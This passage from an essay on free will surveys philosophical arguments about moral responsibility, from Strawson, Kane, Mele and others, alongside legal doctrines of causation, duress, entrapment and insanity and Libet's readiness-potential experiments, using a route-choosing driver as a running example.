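Krausová and Hazan are right that departing from experience can help. If the driver always takes the route with the higher value, she will never return to A, because B keeps yielding 2 and A's value stays where one jam left it. If she ignores the values on Friday and finds A clear, its value rises to 1.25, again higher than B's. However, a rule that randomly sent her down the lower-valued route on one trip in ten would bring the same benefit, so the benefit is not evidence of free will. Ignoring old experience to collect new experience is also part of learning from experience.

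Neither driver chose what counts as a reward. The rule changes the values of the routes, but not what makes a trip worth 4 or −6. Farnsworth (2017), in *Can A Robot Have Free Will?*, requires an agent to evaluate its options by an internally generated goal that represents its overall "master function". On his account, only living organisms, including fairly simple ones that can learn, are known to meet all the conditions for free will. Present-day robots fail mainly because they are not "Kantian wholes", which roughly means things whose parts exist for and by means of one another. That would separate the driver, whose wish to get home quickly grows out of her own needs, from a route planner whose scores an engineer typed in. But evolution and upbringing gave her those needs, so a goal can be internal even if the agent did not choose it.

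### The regress behind the reward

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, builds an argument for free-will scepticism on this point. He calls it the Basic Argument. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for the act, she must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in certain mental respects.
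3. For that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. She could only make such a choice in the light of preferences, values or ideals that she already had.
5. To be truly responsible for having chosen, she must also have chosen those earlier principles, in the light of still earlier ones.
6. This would require her to complete an infinite series of choices, which is impossible.
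7. So nobody is truly responsible for anything.

A short story by Greg Egan, which Cyr (2018) discusses in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, shows how the regress starts. Brain damage has left the narrator, Mark, unable to feel pleasure, and a doctor gives him an artificial network based on records of 4,000 dead men's brains. At first he enjoys almost everything. Then he gets software that lets him set how much pleasure each kind of thing gives him, which the driver could not do with her scores. He makes himself crave fruit instead of junk food because he wants to stay healthy. He is using a preference he already had to choose a new one, and to choose the earlier one too, he would need a third.

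Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but he says that how they try to change, and how far they succeed, depends on how they already are. He thinks this holds whether or not determinism is true, because people aren't responsible for random events in their brains either. By "true" responsibility he means the kind that would make it at least intelligible for heaven and hell to be just. Without it, he argues, punishing people for what they do is exactly as just as punishing them for the natural colour of their hair. He reports that only two of his students rejected the argument in fifteen years, although many philosophers dismiss it.

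Compatibilists reject step 2. They hold that someone is responsible for an act, however she came to be the way she is, as long as constraints such as threats, obsessions or post-hypnotic commands did not cause it. Strawson replies that this is not the responsibility most people have in mind when they ask whether a punishment is just. Another response is to imagine a self, separate from a person's character, that considers what the character inclines her to do and then decides. But this self also decides as it does because of the way it is, unless it decides at random, so the same question applies to it.

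In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman attacks step 2 without assuming compatibilism. He describes two citizens who pass a beggar. One had a good upbringing and stops to help. The other had a bad upbringing and walks on, though he would have helped if he had been raised well. Most of us give the helper more credit, even though neither citizen chose his upbringing. We also tend to believe that people deserve praise only for what they control, which favours Strawson. Strawson supports step 2 by appealing to common sense, but Hartman argues that common sense is divided on it.

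Hartman also thinks the requirement is too strong to be part of ordinary thought. Even a being with an infinite past could not meet it, since it would have to be responsible for its own nature before the act that first made it responsible. He suspects that step 2 seems plausible because we generalise from cases of terrible luck. In one such case, from the philosopher Susan Wolf, a dictator's son called JoJo absorbs his father's cruelty while growing up at his side, and as an adult he has people imprisoned or tortured on a whim. JoJo's upbringing damaged his ability to recognise moral reasons. But people have that ability in the first place because of other traits they didn't choose, so we shouldn't treat all unchosen traits as excuses.

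Instead of a regress, Hartman describes responsibility as emerging gradually. A child who has just become able to recognise reasons and act on them is marginally responsible for her acts. Those acts help form her character, which makes her slightly more responsible for it, and so for what she does next. Strawson could reply that even this first, small responsibility depends on a character the child did not choose. Hartman would answer that step 2 is either false of the responsibility people believe they have or true of a kind they never believed they had.

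Strawson has the stronger argument if the question is whether anyone could deserve hell, but his argument helps much less in understanding smaller differences between agents. A woman who notices that she values speed too much, and learns to value it less, has done something the driver with fixed scores cannot, even though she used other values to do it.

### Self-forming actions

Robert Kane agrees that a person must have had some part in making herself, but he thinks the regress can stop. In *Free Will: New Directions for an Ancient Problem*, he holds that an agent is ultimately responsible for an act only if she is at least partly responsible for anything that is a sufficient reason, cause or motive for it. If her character was sufficient to produce the act, she must be responsible for some earlier acts that formed her character. The series would go back forever unless some acts in her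 life, which Kane calls "self-forming actions", had no sufficient cause or motive. Self-forming actions are fairly rare, and acts that follow entirely from the character they produced can still be done of her own free will. Strawson reads Kane as accepting step 2, but Hartman finds this reading highly dubious because Kane does not think that every free act gets its freedom from an earlier one.

Kane's main example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She feels morally obliged to stop and call for help, but her ambition makes her want to go on. Kane suggests that a conflict like this creates chaos in the brain, which makes it sensitive to tiny undetermined events in single neurons. Her past would then not determine what she does, but she would have her own reasons for either choice. Kane admits that whether brains work like this is a question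 for science.

The usual objection is that the outcome is then a matter of luck. Two businesswomen could be exactly alike up to the moment of choice, with the same memories, values and efforts, yet one stops and the other walks on. Nothing about either of them explains the difference. Strawson asks why, if a partly undetermined effort happens to improve his character, he is "not merely lucky".

Kane answers with cases in which chance might prevent an agent from succeeding. An undetermined event in an assassin's nerves may jerk his arm and make him miss the prime minister. If he hits him, he is clearly responsible, because he did what he was trying to do. Similarly, a husband who breaks his wife's favourite glass table by swinging his arm at it can't blame chance just because he might have failed. Each man wants only one result, so a miss would be an accident, but the businesswoman wants both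 of the options she is choosing between. Kane pictures two neural networks in her brain, one for each choice, each creating noise that the other has to overcome. She is like someone trying to solve two mathematical problems at once, each a distraction from the other. Whichever choice she makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do, on purpose and for her own reasons.

The cases of the assassin and the husband show that people can be responsible for succeeding even when they might have failed. They are less helpful in explaining why one of the businesswoman's efforts succeeded and the other failed. We blame the assassin largely because he was trying to shoot and was not also trying to miss. The businesswoman was trying, equally hard as far as we know, both to help and to leave, and she made no further effort that decided between the two. So Kane can explain how either choice would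 be hers, but which one she made still looks like luck.

*Can Self-Forming Actions Dispel Worries about Luck?* (2017) sets out one defence of Kane, on which we can hold a person torn between conscience and ambition responsible for her choice if she endorsed both in earlier self-forming actions. This defence can't explain her responsibility for the first such action in her life, unless responsibility can begin in the small amounts that Hartman describes. Fiorello (2025) tries to undercut the luck objection by extending Kane's theory and combining it with a narrative view of personal identity. *Self-Forming Actions, Non-Self-Forming Actions, and Indeterminism* challenges the theory's structure, arguing that if Kane is right about how nature works, all choices are undetermined and his distinction between acts that form a character and acts that follow from it fails.

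### Twins with different pasts

Harry Frankfurt's account of second-order desires (desires about desires) in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) does not depend on a person's past. Whether she has the will she wants depends only on the present structure of her desires, and Frankfurt accepts that somebody else could be responsible for that structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of theory internalist, whereas an externalist theory also considers how the agent acquired her desires.

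Alfred Mele's best-known case against internalism, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), involves two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth, after years of careful thought, values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase the competing ones. Beth wakes up as Ann's psychological twin. She now works all day, wants to be the kind of person who does, and endorses this on reflection. If only a person's present psychological structure counts, as internalism holds, Beth is as free as Ann. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not, and concludes that history must matter.

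We can also make the two route learners into twins by supposing that somebody copies the driver's values into her neighbour's head on Thursday night. On Friday he avoids A because of a jam he never sat in. His own experience could correct this if he tried A again, because each trip halves the weight of the old value, leaving only about 3 per cent of it after five trips. Suppose instead that somebody changes how he scores trips, so that he gives a slow trip a 4 and a quick one a −6. No amount of driving will correct that, because he will judge every trip by the implanted standard. This is closer to what happened to Beth, because she would use her new values to examine those same values.

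The same difficulty affects accounts that consider a person's history only through her present attitudes toward it. John Christman proposes that a desire is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how it arose. Weimer, in *Beyond History*, doubts that this condition can distinguish between psychological twins, because a person's present mental structure determines how she would respond. Beth might well judge her brainwashing by Ann's values and be grateful for it.

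Cyr defends Frankfurt with a harsher version of the story. In this version, Beth has worked for years to become kind, and the psychologists replace her values overnight with those of Chuck, who trained himself to enjoy cruelty without guilt. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, fully approves of the desire, and kills him. Cyr argues that she may still act freely, because everyone's first free act must come from a character they did not control. If such a character ruled out freedom, nobody could ever become free. He allows that Beth is less free than an ordinary adult, just as a novice tennis player has less control over her serve than an expert.

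Cyr's argument works against anyone who requires a person to have chosen all her values, but it doesn't show that Beth's history is irrelevant. Beth had already examined and improved her values when the psychologists destroyed them, whereas a child's first values replace nothing. Mele's condition excludes only values implanted by bypassing capacities the person already had, so he can accept that the child acts freely and deny that Beth does. Treating Beth's history as relevant also fits better with Cyr's own view that freedom comes in degrees, because something in her past makes her less free.

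John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require more than the absence of bypassing. On their account, a way of deliberating becomes an agent's own when she takes responsibility for it, usually while growing up. To do this, she has to see that her choices affect the world, accept that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them, and base these beliefs on suitable evidence. The evidence requirement is meant to exclude beliefs that a manipulator planted. Beth took responsibility for her old way of deliberating, but not for the one the psychologists installed.

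This condition gives a plausible answer about Beth, but the answer depends on how we count ways of deliberating. If she still reasons as she always did and only her values have changed, perhaps she has owned her way of deliberating all along. Another problem is that someone whom Strawson has convinced that blame is never fair no longer meets the second requirement, and it would be strange if he could escape blame for a robbery that way. Mele's negative condition avoids both problems because it concerns what others did to the agent, not what she believes about herself.

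### Resetting the criteria

The neuroscientist Peter Tse has proposed a way for a brain to do some of this self-shaping. As Krausová and Hazan summarise *The Neural Basis of Free Will* (2013), a neuron responds only when its input meets certain criteria, so the current criteria constrain what a person decides. But after a decision, neurons can rapidly reprogram themselves and set new criteria for later ones. Tse calls this "criterial causation" and locates freedom in it. After Thursday's jam, for example, the driver might resolve to take B whenever the radio reports a queue on A. When the radio reports one on Friday, she turns almost without thinking. The report triggers the turn only because of the criterion she set the night before.

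The proposal has a clear advantage over the idea that a will must create itself, because a decision has to change only the causes of later decisions, not its own. It also brings Krausová and Hazan closer to Manzotti than their definition suggests. In discussing Tse, they accept that a person bases her decisions on previous experience, and on this view she can set an old lesson aside by changing how it will affect later decisions.

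Strawson's 1994 paper already contains an objection to any theory of this kind. Even if people use procedures to reshape their own motives and characters, they choose those procedures, and carry them out as they do, because of how they already are. If we trace this back, we reach a first procedure that came from heredity, environment or chance. This is still true if neurons are fast and their inputs are partly random.

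Resetting is also too common to be sufficient for free will. Every trip resets the value that will decide the driver's next turn, so the simple rule she began with already changes the criteria for later choices, though it never changes the scores. To explain why she is freer than that rule, Tse's mechanism has to let her revise what she counts as a good trip. Krausová and Hazan find the proposal promising and recommend artificial neural networks as a way to copy it. They concede that even if a machine copied the neurons' activity perfectly, it would be "a mere presumption" that the machine had free will.

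## What criminal and contract law counts as a free choice

Strawson's regress would apply to every defendant, but courts do not accept it as a defence. Judges presume that an adult acts freely, and they recognise a fairly short list of influences that defeat this presumption.

In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the US Supreme Court linked belief in free will to the idea of crime itself. After hunting on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan, Morissette drove off in broad daylight with three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings, which he sold for $84. He told investigators that he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge told the jury that this belief was no defence, because Morissette had meant to take the casings. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction. Justice Jackson wrote that the requirement of a guilty mind is as persistent in mature legal systems as "belief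 in freedom of the human will" and in the resulting ability and duty to choose between good and evil.

Jackson accepted that some offences, such as selling adulterated milk, require no guilty mind. He justified them partly by saying that the accused can usually prevent the violation with reasonable care. So even for these offences, he assumed without argument that people have some control over what they do.

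The House of Lords was more explicit in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin for Marco Bosque and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself and died. The Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because Bosque had chosen to inject himself and knew what he was doing. *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal-law blog, reproduces the key passage, which begins, "The criminal law generally assumes the existence of free will." The passage lists exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and those not fully responsible for their actions, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake. Outside these exceptions, if an adult makes a voluntary and informed decision, nobody else counts as having caused it. The usual shorthand for such a decision is "free, deliberate and informed".

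Bosque's decision could still have had causes. The Lords quoted the jurist Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging someone to do something, or telling them it will pay, can make them much more likely to do it but does not cause them to do it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. Williams also had a practical reason for this distinction. If persuading someone to commit a crime counted as causing it, every instigator would be a principal offender, and lawyers would not need the separate category of accomplice.

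In *Kennedy and Unlawful Act Manslaughter*, Cherkassky questions whether this reasoning fits the "fright and flight" cases, in which someone gets hurt while escaping an attacker. Courts can hold the attacker responsible for the injury, even though the victim chose to run or jump. Fear seems to make the difference, but it leaves some people with more choice than others.

*R v Wallace* (2018) was a harder case. As the Court of Appeal's *Wallace, R v* recounts, Berlinah Wallace threw sulphuric acid over Mark van Dongen, which left him completely paralysed and in constant, unbearable pain. Doctors in Belgium lawfully ended his life at his request. The trial judge ruled that his request and the doctors' actions were free, voluntary and independent of what Wallace had done, so she had not caused his death. The appeal judges ordered a retrial because, as Card and Molloy (2018) explain in *Card,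 Cross & Jones Criminal Law*, a jury could still find that she had caused it despite these choices. Van Dongen knew exactly what he was asking for, but it was unclear whether a choice to escape an injury can be independent of the person who inflicted it. According to Albion Chambers' *Adam Vaitilingam QC secures conviction in groundbreaking case*, the second jury acquitted Wallace of murder, and she received a life sentence for throwing the acid.

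### Movements that are not acts

Criminal liability normally requires a voluntary act. The clearest example of an involuntary movement is one that someone else forces on a person's body, as when a passenger shoves the driver's arm and the car swerves. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, also counts reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep and conduct under hypnosis as involuntary.

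In the best-known sleepwalking case, Kenneth Parks drove some 20 kilometres one night in 1987 to the home of his parents-in-law, where he killed one of them and seriously injured the other. He then drove to a police station to report what he had done. The expert witnesses agreed that he had been asleep, and Global Health Rights records his evidence that he got on very well with both of them. The jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in *R. v. Parks* (1992). His behaviour looked goal-directed from the outside, because he had to steer and follow roads to reach the house.

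Everyone accepted that Parks's acts were involuntary if he was asleep. They disputed whether a "disease of the mind" had caused them. If it had, he would have received an insanity verdict instead of an outright acquittal. Spitz and Grant (1993), in *R. v. Parks*, complain that the judges neither clarified the test nor explained how to classify sleepwalking.

When defendants claim they acted involuntarily, English courts have relied on whether the cause came from outside the person. In *R v Quick* (1973), a diabetic nurse could argue that he had acted involuntarily because injected insulin had lowered his blood sugar. In *R v Burgess* (1991), the Court of Appeal treated violent sleepwalking as insanity because its cause was internal. An external cause therefore helps the defendant more than an internal one, even if he had the same degree of control in both cases. This part of the law has more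 to do with whether the episode may recur than with how free the person was.

### Threats

A driver who takes the coast road because a man is pointing a gun at her acts voluntarily in this sense, so she needs the separate defence of duress. Under the Model Penal Code, she must have acted because of unlawful force, or the threat of it, against herself or another person. It must also be force or a threat that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist". The defence is not available to people who recklessly put themselves where such threats were likely.

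New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *State v. Toscano* (1977) that duress is a defence to crimes other than murder if a reasonably firm person would have given in to the threat. Joseph Toscano, a chiropractor, had made out a false medical report for an insurance fraud. He said that the organiser had telephoned him with threats against him and his wife. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider duress because the threatened harm was not imminent. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, at which the jury could consider the lack of immediacy when applying the test.

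Under the Code, as in Frankfurt's account, a threat excuses people only if it explains why they acted. But the defence doesn't depend on whether this particular defendant could have resisted. The drafters' commentary allows a jury to consider his size, strength, age and health, but not his temperament. Duress is therefore partly a judgement about how much courage we can fairly demand of each other. A very timid man who could not resist a minor threat has no defence, while an unusually brave man who could have resisted a terrible one may have a defence if he gave in.

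### Invitations from the police

Entrapment involves temptation rather than threats. In American federal law, a defendant can plead entrapment when government agents induced him to commit a crime he was not already disposed to commit.

The defendant in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), a Nebraska farmer, had ordered two magazines with photographs of nude boys when it was legal to do so. After Congress changed the law, two government agencies wrote to him over 26 months, using five fictitious organisations and a bogus pen pal. Some of the letters presented the material as a matter of free expression. Jacobson eventually ordered an illegal magazine. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four because the prosecution had not proved that his disposition to break the law was "independent and not the product of" the government's attention. The dissenting justices pointed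 out that agents had offered to sell him such material only twice, and that he had ordered it both times.

The majority used "independent" to mean something close to *unprompted*, since it mattered whether Jacobson was disposed to commit the crime before anyone approached him. But the rule cannot be only about his freedom. If a private acquaintance had sent him the same letters over the same 26 months, they would have affected him in the same way, but he would have had no entrapment defence. The doctrine also limits what the police may do to create crimes, which probably explains why the sender matters.

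### Pressure on contracts and wills

Courts accept weaker pressure as a reason to cancel an agreement than as an excuse for a crime. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), police had arrested a Californian schoolteacher for homosexual activity, which was then a crime. He had gone about 40 hours without sleep when his school's principal and the superintendent came to his flat. They told him he had no time to consult a lawyer and that the school would publicise the case if he didn't resign at once. He signed a resignation letter. A court later dismissed the charges against him.

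The California Court of Appeal found no duress, because the school had a legal right to begin dismissing him, but it let him sue on the ground of undue influence, which means excessive pressure on an unusually susceptible person. The judges listed typical signs of such pressure, including an unusual time or place, insistence on finishing immediately, several persuaders against one person, and a lack of independent advice. They also accepted that a contract obtained through ordinary persuasion is valid.

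*Hall v Hall* (1868) is the classic English statement of how far others may influence a person's will. Relatives may appeal to a dying person's affection, gratitude or pity, but they may not apply pressure that would "overpower the volition without convincing the judgment". This rule resembles Mele's requirement that nobody bypass a person's critical faculties, though Mele had brainwashing in mind, while judges are usually concerned with pressure from the person's children or carers.

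The difference between contract and criminal law may have as much to do with remedies as with freedom. A judge who cancels a contract signed under pressure can often return both sides to roughly where they started, but acquitting someone who committed a crime under the same pressure would do nothing for the victim.

### Secret manipulation

The criminal case *R v Kingston* (1994) resembles Pereboom's first story about Professor Plum, in which scientists make Plum more selfish shortly before he kills. A man with paedophilic inclinations that he normally controlled sexually abused a boy after, he said, a blackmailer had secretly drugged him. The Court of Appeal thought he might deserve an acquittal if he had formed the intention only because somebody else had drugged him. The House of Lords rejected this and held, as The Independent reported, that no general principle excuses a defendant whose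 intention arose through no fault of his own.

Plum would presumably be guilty too, because he still intends to kill. But the ruling does not support the philosophers who say a manipulated agent can be fully to blame. The Lords distinguished whether an act is criminal from its moral character and from the appropriate punishment, so a judge could still give a drugged defendant a lighter sentence.

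Judges disagreed more sharply about a case in which the victim was the person deceived. Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old retired teacher, died in 2015, probably from whisky combined with the prescribed sedative Dalmane. Benjamin Field had posed as his loving partner to get him to change his will. Prosecutors alleged that Field gave him the whisky in person, intending it to kill him. The trial judge told the jury that Field could have caused the death even if Farquhar agreed to drink, unless he knew that the drink was meant to kill him. The jury convicted Field of murder in 2019.

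The Court of Appeal's *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026) explains why an earlier panel upheld Field's conviction in 2021. Those judges compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a companion has promised to rescue him, but secretly means to let him drown. The swimmer knows he is swimming, but the false promise hides how dangerous it is. Similarly, they reasoned, Farquhar thought he was drinking with someone who loved him and would look after him.

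In April 2026 a new panel quashed the conviction, holding that Field's secret intention did not make Farquhar's decision to drink any less free, deliberate and informed (Court of Appeal, 2026). The court saw no material difference between Field's conduct with the whisky and Kennedy's with the heroin. It also faulted the trial judge for letting the jury convict without deciding how Farquhar came to take the Dalmane, which Field might have given him secretly. The judges found no evidence that Farquhar believed the drinking was dangerous, according to Solicitors Journal's *Benjamin Field murder conviction quashed*.

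The prosecution appealed, and the issues before the UK Supreme Court (2026) included whether to reconsider *Kennedy* altogether. Later that year, five justices agreed that the jury directions had been wrong. LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial* quotes Lord Leggatt as saying that the effects of alcohol "do not depend on the intention of the person who pours you a drink". Field faces a retrial.

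Leggatt's argument resembles Fischer's reply about the goddess Diana, that a distant planner's intentions do not by themselves change how an agent decides. It is convincing about the whisky, which was equally strong whoever poured it, but less so about the company, because a friend who will call an ambulance makes heavy drinking safer than one who will not. The swimmer, however, goes into the water because of his companion's promise, so to make the two cases alike, prosecutors would have to show that Farquhar drank as he did because he was counting on Field's help.

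The decision leaves other parts of the deception punishable. Field had admitted fraud and burglary before the murder trial and received a concurrent 16-year sentence for those offences. Posing as someone's partner to obtain a will can therefore be a serious crime, even though the deceived person can still make some free decisions during the relationship.

### Disordered minds

The insanity defense rests on a defect in the defendant's own thinking and doesn't require that anyone else pushed, threatened or deceived him. Under the English M'Naghten rules of 1843, he must show that a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or from knowing that it was wrong. Under the Model Penal Code, he need only have lacked "substantial capacity" to appreciate that his conduct was wrong or to conform it to the law.

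*The Supreme Court hands down judgment in Lewis-Ranwell* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) describes how Lewis-Ranwell killed three elderly men in February 2019 during a serious psychotic episode. The jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity, but he is still in Broadmoor, a secure hospital. An insanity verdict removes blame but doesn't necessarily free the defendant, which is one reason defendants like Parks prefer to argue that they didn't act at all.

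English law also has the partial defence of diminished responsibility, which reduces murder to manslaughter. WLR Daily's *Regina v Williams (Dean Arthur)* (2013) reports that, under the original wording of the Homicide Act 1957, mental responsibility meant how far someone's acts were "the choice of a free and rational mind", which makes freedom a matter of degree.

A disorder can also affect whether a victim's choice was free. Eloise Parry died after taking DNP, a toxic chemical that Rebelo had sold her as a slimming aid. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Distinguishing capacity and autonomy* reports his defence that she had freely decided to take it despite having a personality disorder and an eating disorder. A jury convicted him of manslaughter. The Court of Appeal (2021) dismissed his appeal, explaining that her choice would have been the legal cause of her death only if it was, or might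 have been, fully free, voluntary and informed. Otherwise the jury could find that his breach of duty was a substantial cause. Parry and Bosque both took the substance themselves, so the difference between the cases had to be in how each of them came to decide.

The German Civil Code makes freedom of the will an explicit condition of contracting. Under section 104, people lack the capacity to contract if they are in a lasting state of pathological mental disturbance that "excludes the free determination of the will". Section 105 makes their declarations void, even if the other party noticed nothing and the bargain was fair. In a 1995 decision, the Federal Court of Justice asked whether the person could still weigh the arguments for and against and decide accordingly. It said that people cannot do this if, for example, their disturbance lets other people's influence dominate their will excessively.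 Under this test, people can be open to influence and still choose freely, as long as they can assess that influence. Healthy people who agree to something because of fraud or an unlawful threat fall under section 123 instead, and their agreements stand unless they cancel them.

### A deprived upbringing

None of these doctrines excuses people because of how they grew up. In his dissent in *United States v. Alexander* (1973), the American judge David Bazelon argued that this might be a mistake. Two black men, Alexander and Murdock, had quarrelled with a group of white marines in a Washington hamburger restaurant, and the quarrel ended in a shooting that killed two marines. Murdock said he had fired after hearing a racial insult. A psychiatrist testified that Murdock was not mentally ill in the usual sense but had an abnormal mental condition that weakened his control of his behaviour. His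 lawyer traced the condition to a childhood of poverty and racism in the Watts district of Los Angeles. The trial judge told the jurors that they were not concerned with whether a man had a "rotten social background".

The majority upheld the convictions, but Bazelon would have given Murdock a new trial. He wanted jurors to ask whether a defendant's mental or emotional processes, or his control of his behaviour, were so impaired that they could not justly hold him responsible. It would not matter whether disease or deprivation caused the impairment. He admitted that if Murdock were acquitted, he might still be dangerous, and doctors could not treat him for his childhood.

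American courts have not adopted deprivation as an excuse in its own right. One reason is that an insanity defence requires a mental disease or defect, and poverty is neither. Another is that most people who grow up in poverty never commit a serious violent crime, so a deprived childhood alone doesn't prove that someone couldn't obey the law. Judges would also struggle to limit the excuse, because everyone's character has causes they didn't choose.

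That last reason is the most interesting for free will, but it doesn't quite answer Bazelon, who claimed only that a severe impairment excuses, whatever caused it. Wolf's JoJo, the dictator's son who can no longer recognise moral reasons, would be a good candidate for that excuse. Murdock's case is less clear, because his psychiatrist described weakened control rather than an inability to tell right from wrong. Under Bazelon's test, the jurors could still have heard the evidence about his life and decided how it had affected him.

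### Whether causes excuse

The legal scholar Stephen Morse, who replied to Bazelon in 1976, later coined the term "fundamental psycholegal error" for a mistake he sees in many such arguments. It is the belief that an act is excusable if we find a cause for it, particularly an abnormal one such as a brain lesion or a terrible childhood. Morse objects that all behaviour has causes. If causation excused, nobody would be responsible, and judges could not distinguish psychotic defendants from anyone else.

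He holds that only two things excuse: a lack of capacity for rational thought, and compulsion, which he explains as a choice so hard that we can't fairly expect people to avoid doing wrong. The treatment of young children shows why this fits the law better. Courts excuse a six-year-old because she can't yet reason well enough, not because determinism is truer of her than of her parents. A cause still matters as evidence if it shows that the defendant lacked one of the relevant capacities.

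In "For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything" (2004), the psychologists Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen accept that legal doctrine requires only a general capacity for rational behaviour, and that discoveries about the brain are unlikely to show that people lack it. But they argue that ordinary people support retribution because they believe in a stronger, libertarian freedom, in which the mind is more than a mechanism. They predict that as neuroscience makes the mechanism easier to see, people will stop believing that criminals deserve to suffer. Punishment would then need another justification, such as deterrence.

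Greene and Cohen's main example is Mr Puppet, who commits a murder during a drug deal. At his trial, a scientist testifies that he and his colleagues chose every gene in Mr Puppet's body and planned every significant event in his life so that he would become a criminal. Mr Puppet is rational, so the law would convict him. Greene and Cohen think most of us would see him as partly a victim, and they find no relevant difference between him and an ordinary murderer, except that nobody designed the ordinary murderer's genes and circumstances. Their argument is close to Pereboom's, so compatibilists can reply to both in the same way.

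Fenyk (2026), in *Freedom of Will as a Prerequisite for Criminal Liability*, recounts how the Italian criminologist Enrico Ferri denied free will in 1878 and attributed crime to biology, climate, poverty and education. Ferri wanted courts to assess how dangerous an offender was rather than how guilty. Fenyk says that the Czech Criminal Code still requires that a defendant could control his actions, and that compromise positions now largely bridge the conflict between Ferri's school and its opponents. Norrie, in *Freewill, determinism and criminal justice* (online 2018), notes that lawyers widely think criminal justice presupposes free will, although some judges on occasion accept determinism as a working explanation of crime.

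Morse describes the existing law better than his opponents do. None of the tests for duress, insanity or undue influence depends on whether determinism is true, so a judge could believe in determinism and still apply all of them. But Greene and Cohen are asking whether punishment can keep its moral support, and a description of doctrine can't settle that. Morse needs a further argument that a rational person deserves to suffer for what he did, and Strawson would deny that anyone does. Greene and Cohen's prediction is about public opinion, so court decisions are weak evidence for or against it. Still, the law's survival since Ferri suggests that a scientific case against free will won't change criminal law quickly. It is also unclear what the brain experiments usually cited in this debate measure.

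### The meanings that judges use

In both criminal and private law, courts most consistently use "free" to mean *uncoerced*. The law does not use it to mean *uncaused*. A choice normally remains free even if someone else prompted it, as Williams's example of urging and persuading implies, and the entrapment rule in *Jacobson* protects people only from prompting by the state.

Courts are inconsistent about whether a free choice must be unmanipulated. Someone who agreed to a contract because of fraud can often escape it, but Kingston's drugging did not excuse his crime, and Field's hidden motive did not make Farquhar's drinking unfree. The outcome seems to depend on whether the manipulation left the person ignorant of what he was doing or unable to judge it, and on what remedy the court is asked to give.

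Lodwich treats being *resistant*, or difficult to influence, as a measure of how free a system is. The law instead presumes that people are free and demands firmness of them, so under the duress standard a defendant who gives in too easily remains responsible. Insanity and the German rule on capacity add a condition missing from all five meanings: a person must be able to weigh reasons and act on them. Someone who cannot do this may lack legal freedom even if nobody has threatened, prompted or deceived her.

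## Experiments on people: self-started action and the effect of situations

Greene and Cohen expected brain research to weaken the public's belief in free will. The experiments people usually cite for this involve a movement that the volunteer has no reason to make. She bends a wrist or presses a button whenever she feels like it, while an experimenter records the brain activity that precedes the movement. Such studies bear on whether people's actions are *unprompted*. Social psychologists instead put people in a situation where something is at stake, change one detail, and count how many then behave differently. Their results bear mainly on whether people's goals are *resistant*.

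### Libet's clock

Physiologists have known since 1965 that a slow shift in voltage, called the readiness potential, appears at the scalp up to a second or more before people move at a time they choose. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether people become aware of wanting to move before or after this shift begins. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) recruited six college students and based their results on five of them.

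Each student watched a spot of light travel round a small screen like the second hand of a clock, but completing each circle in 2.56 seconds. After the first circle, the student could flick the fingers or wrist of the right hand at any moment. The experimenters told students to let the urge "appear on its own at any time". After each movement, the student reported where the spot had been when the wish to move first appeared. Electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential. The experimenters could not measure this potential reliably for a single movement, so they averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time.

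When students said they had planned none of the 40 movements, the readiness potential usually began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The students reported wishing to move only about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, so the brain activity seemed to precede the wish by about 350 milliseconds. In series where students had planned some of the movements, the potential began about a second before the muscle became active. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act unconsciously.

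The students' reports were not very exact. When Libet asked them to time the movement itself, they placed it about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active, although movement follows muscle activity. They also reported a weak pulse to the hand about 50 milliseconds too early. Correcting the reported time of the wish to move for that second error puts the wish about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which widens the gap between the start of the potential and the wish. Errors of this size matter in a few series where the potential began late and the gap averaged only 87 milliseconds, but they are too small to account for the usual gap of 350 milliseconds.

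*Timing and awareness of movement decisions* notes that other laboratories have found the same order of events. Dominik, Dostál and colleagues (2018) published the recordings from one replication attempt in *EEG data and introspective reports from the Libet's experiment replication*. The timings are therefore fairly secure, but it is much less clear that the start of the readiness potential is the start of a decision.

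Libet did not think his results disproved free will. His students sometimes felt an urge to move but didn't act on it, and he thought people might be able to veto a movement after the brain had begun to prepare it. *Free will beyond confusion* (2026) illustrates the same point with someone who feels like pouring juice over another person's sweater but doesn't do it.

A simpler objection, from *The performance of mind* (2026), is that the students had consciously decided to move when they agreed to do the experiment, before any readiness potential began. They left open only the exact moment. Suppose the driver decides at breakfast to go home by the coast, and that evening her hands start to turn the wheel a third of a second before she notices the wish to turn it. We would normally still say that she chose the coast road.

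### Predicting left or right

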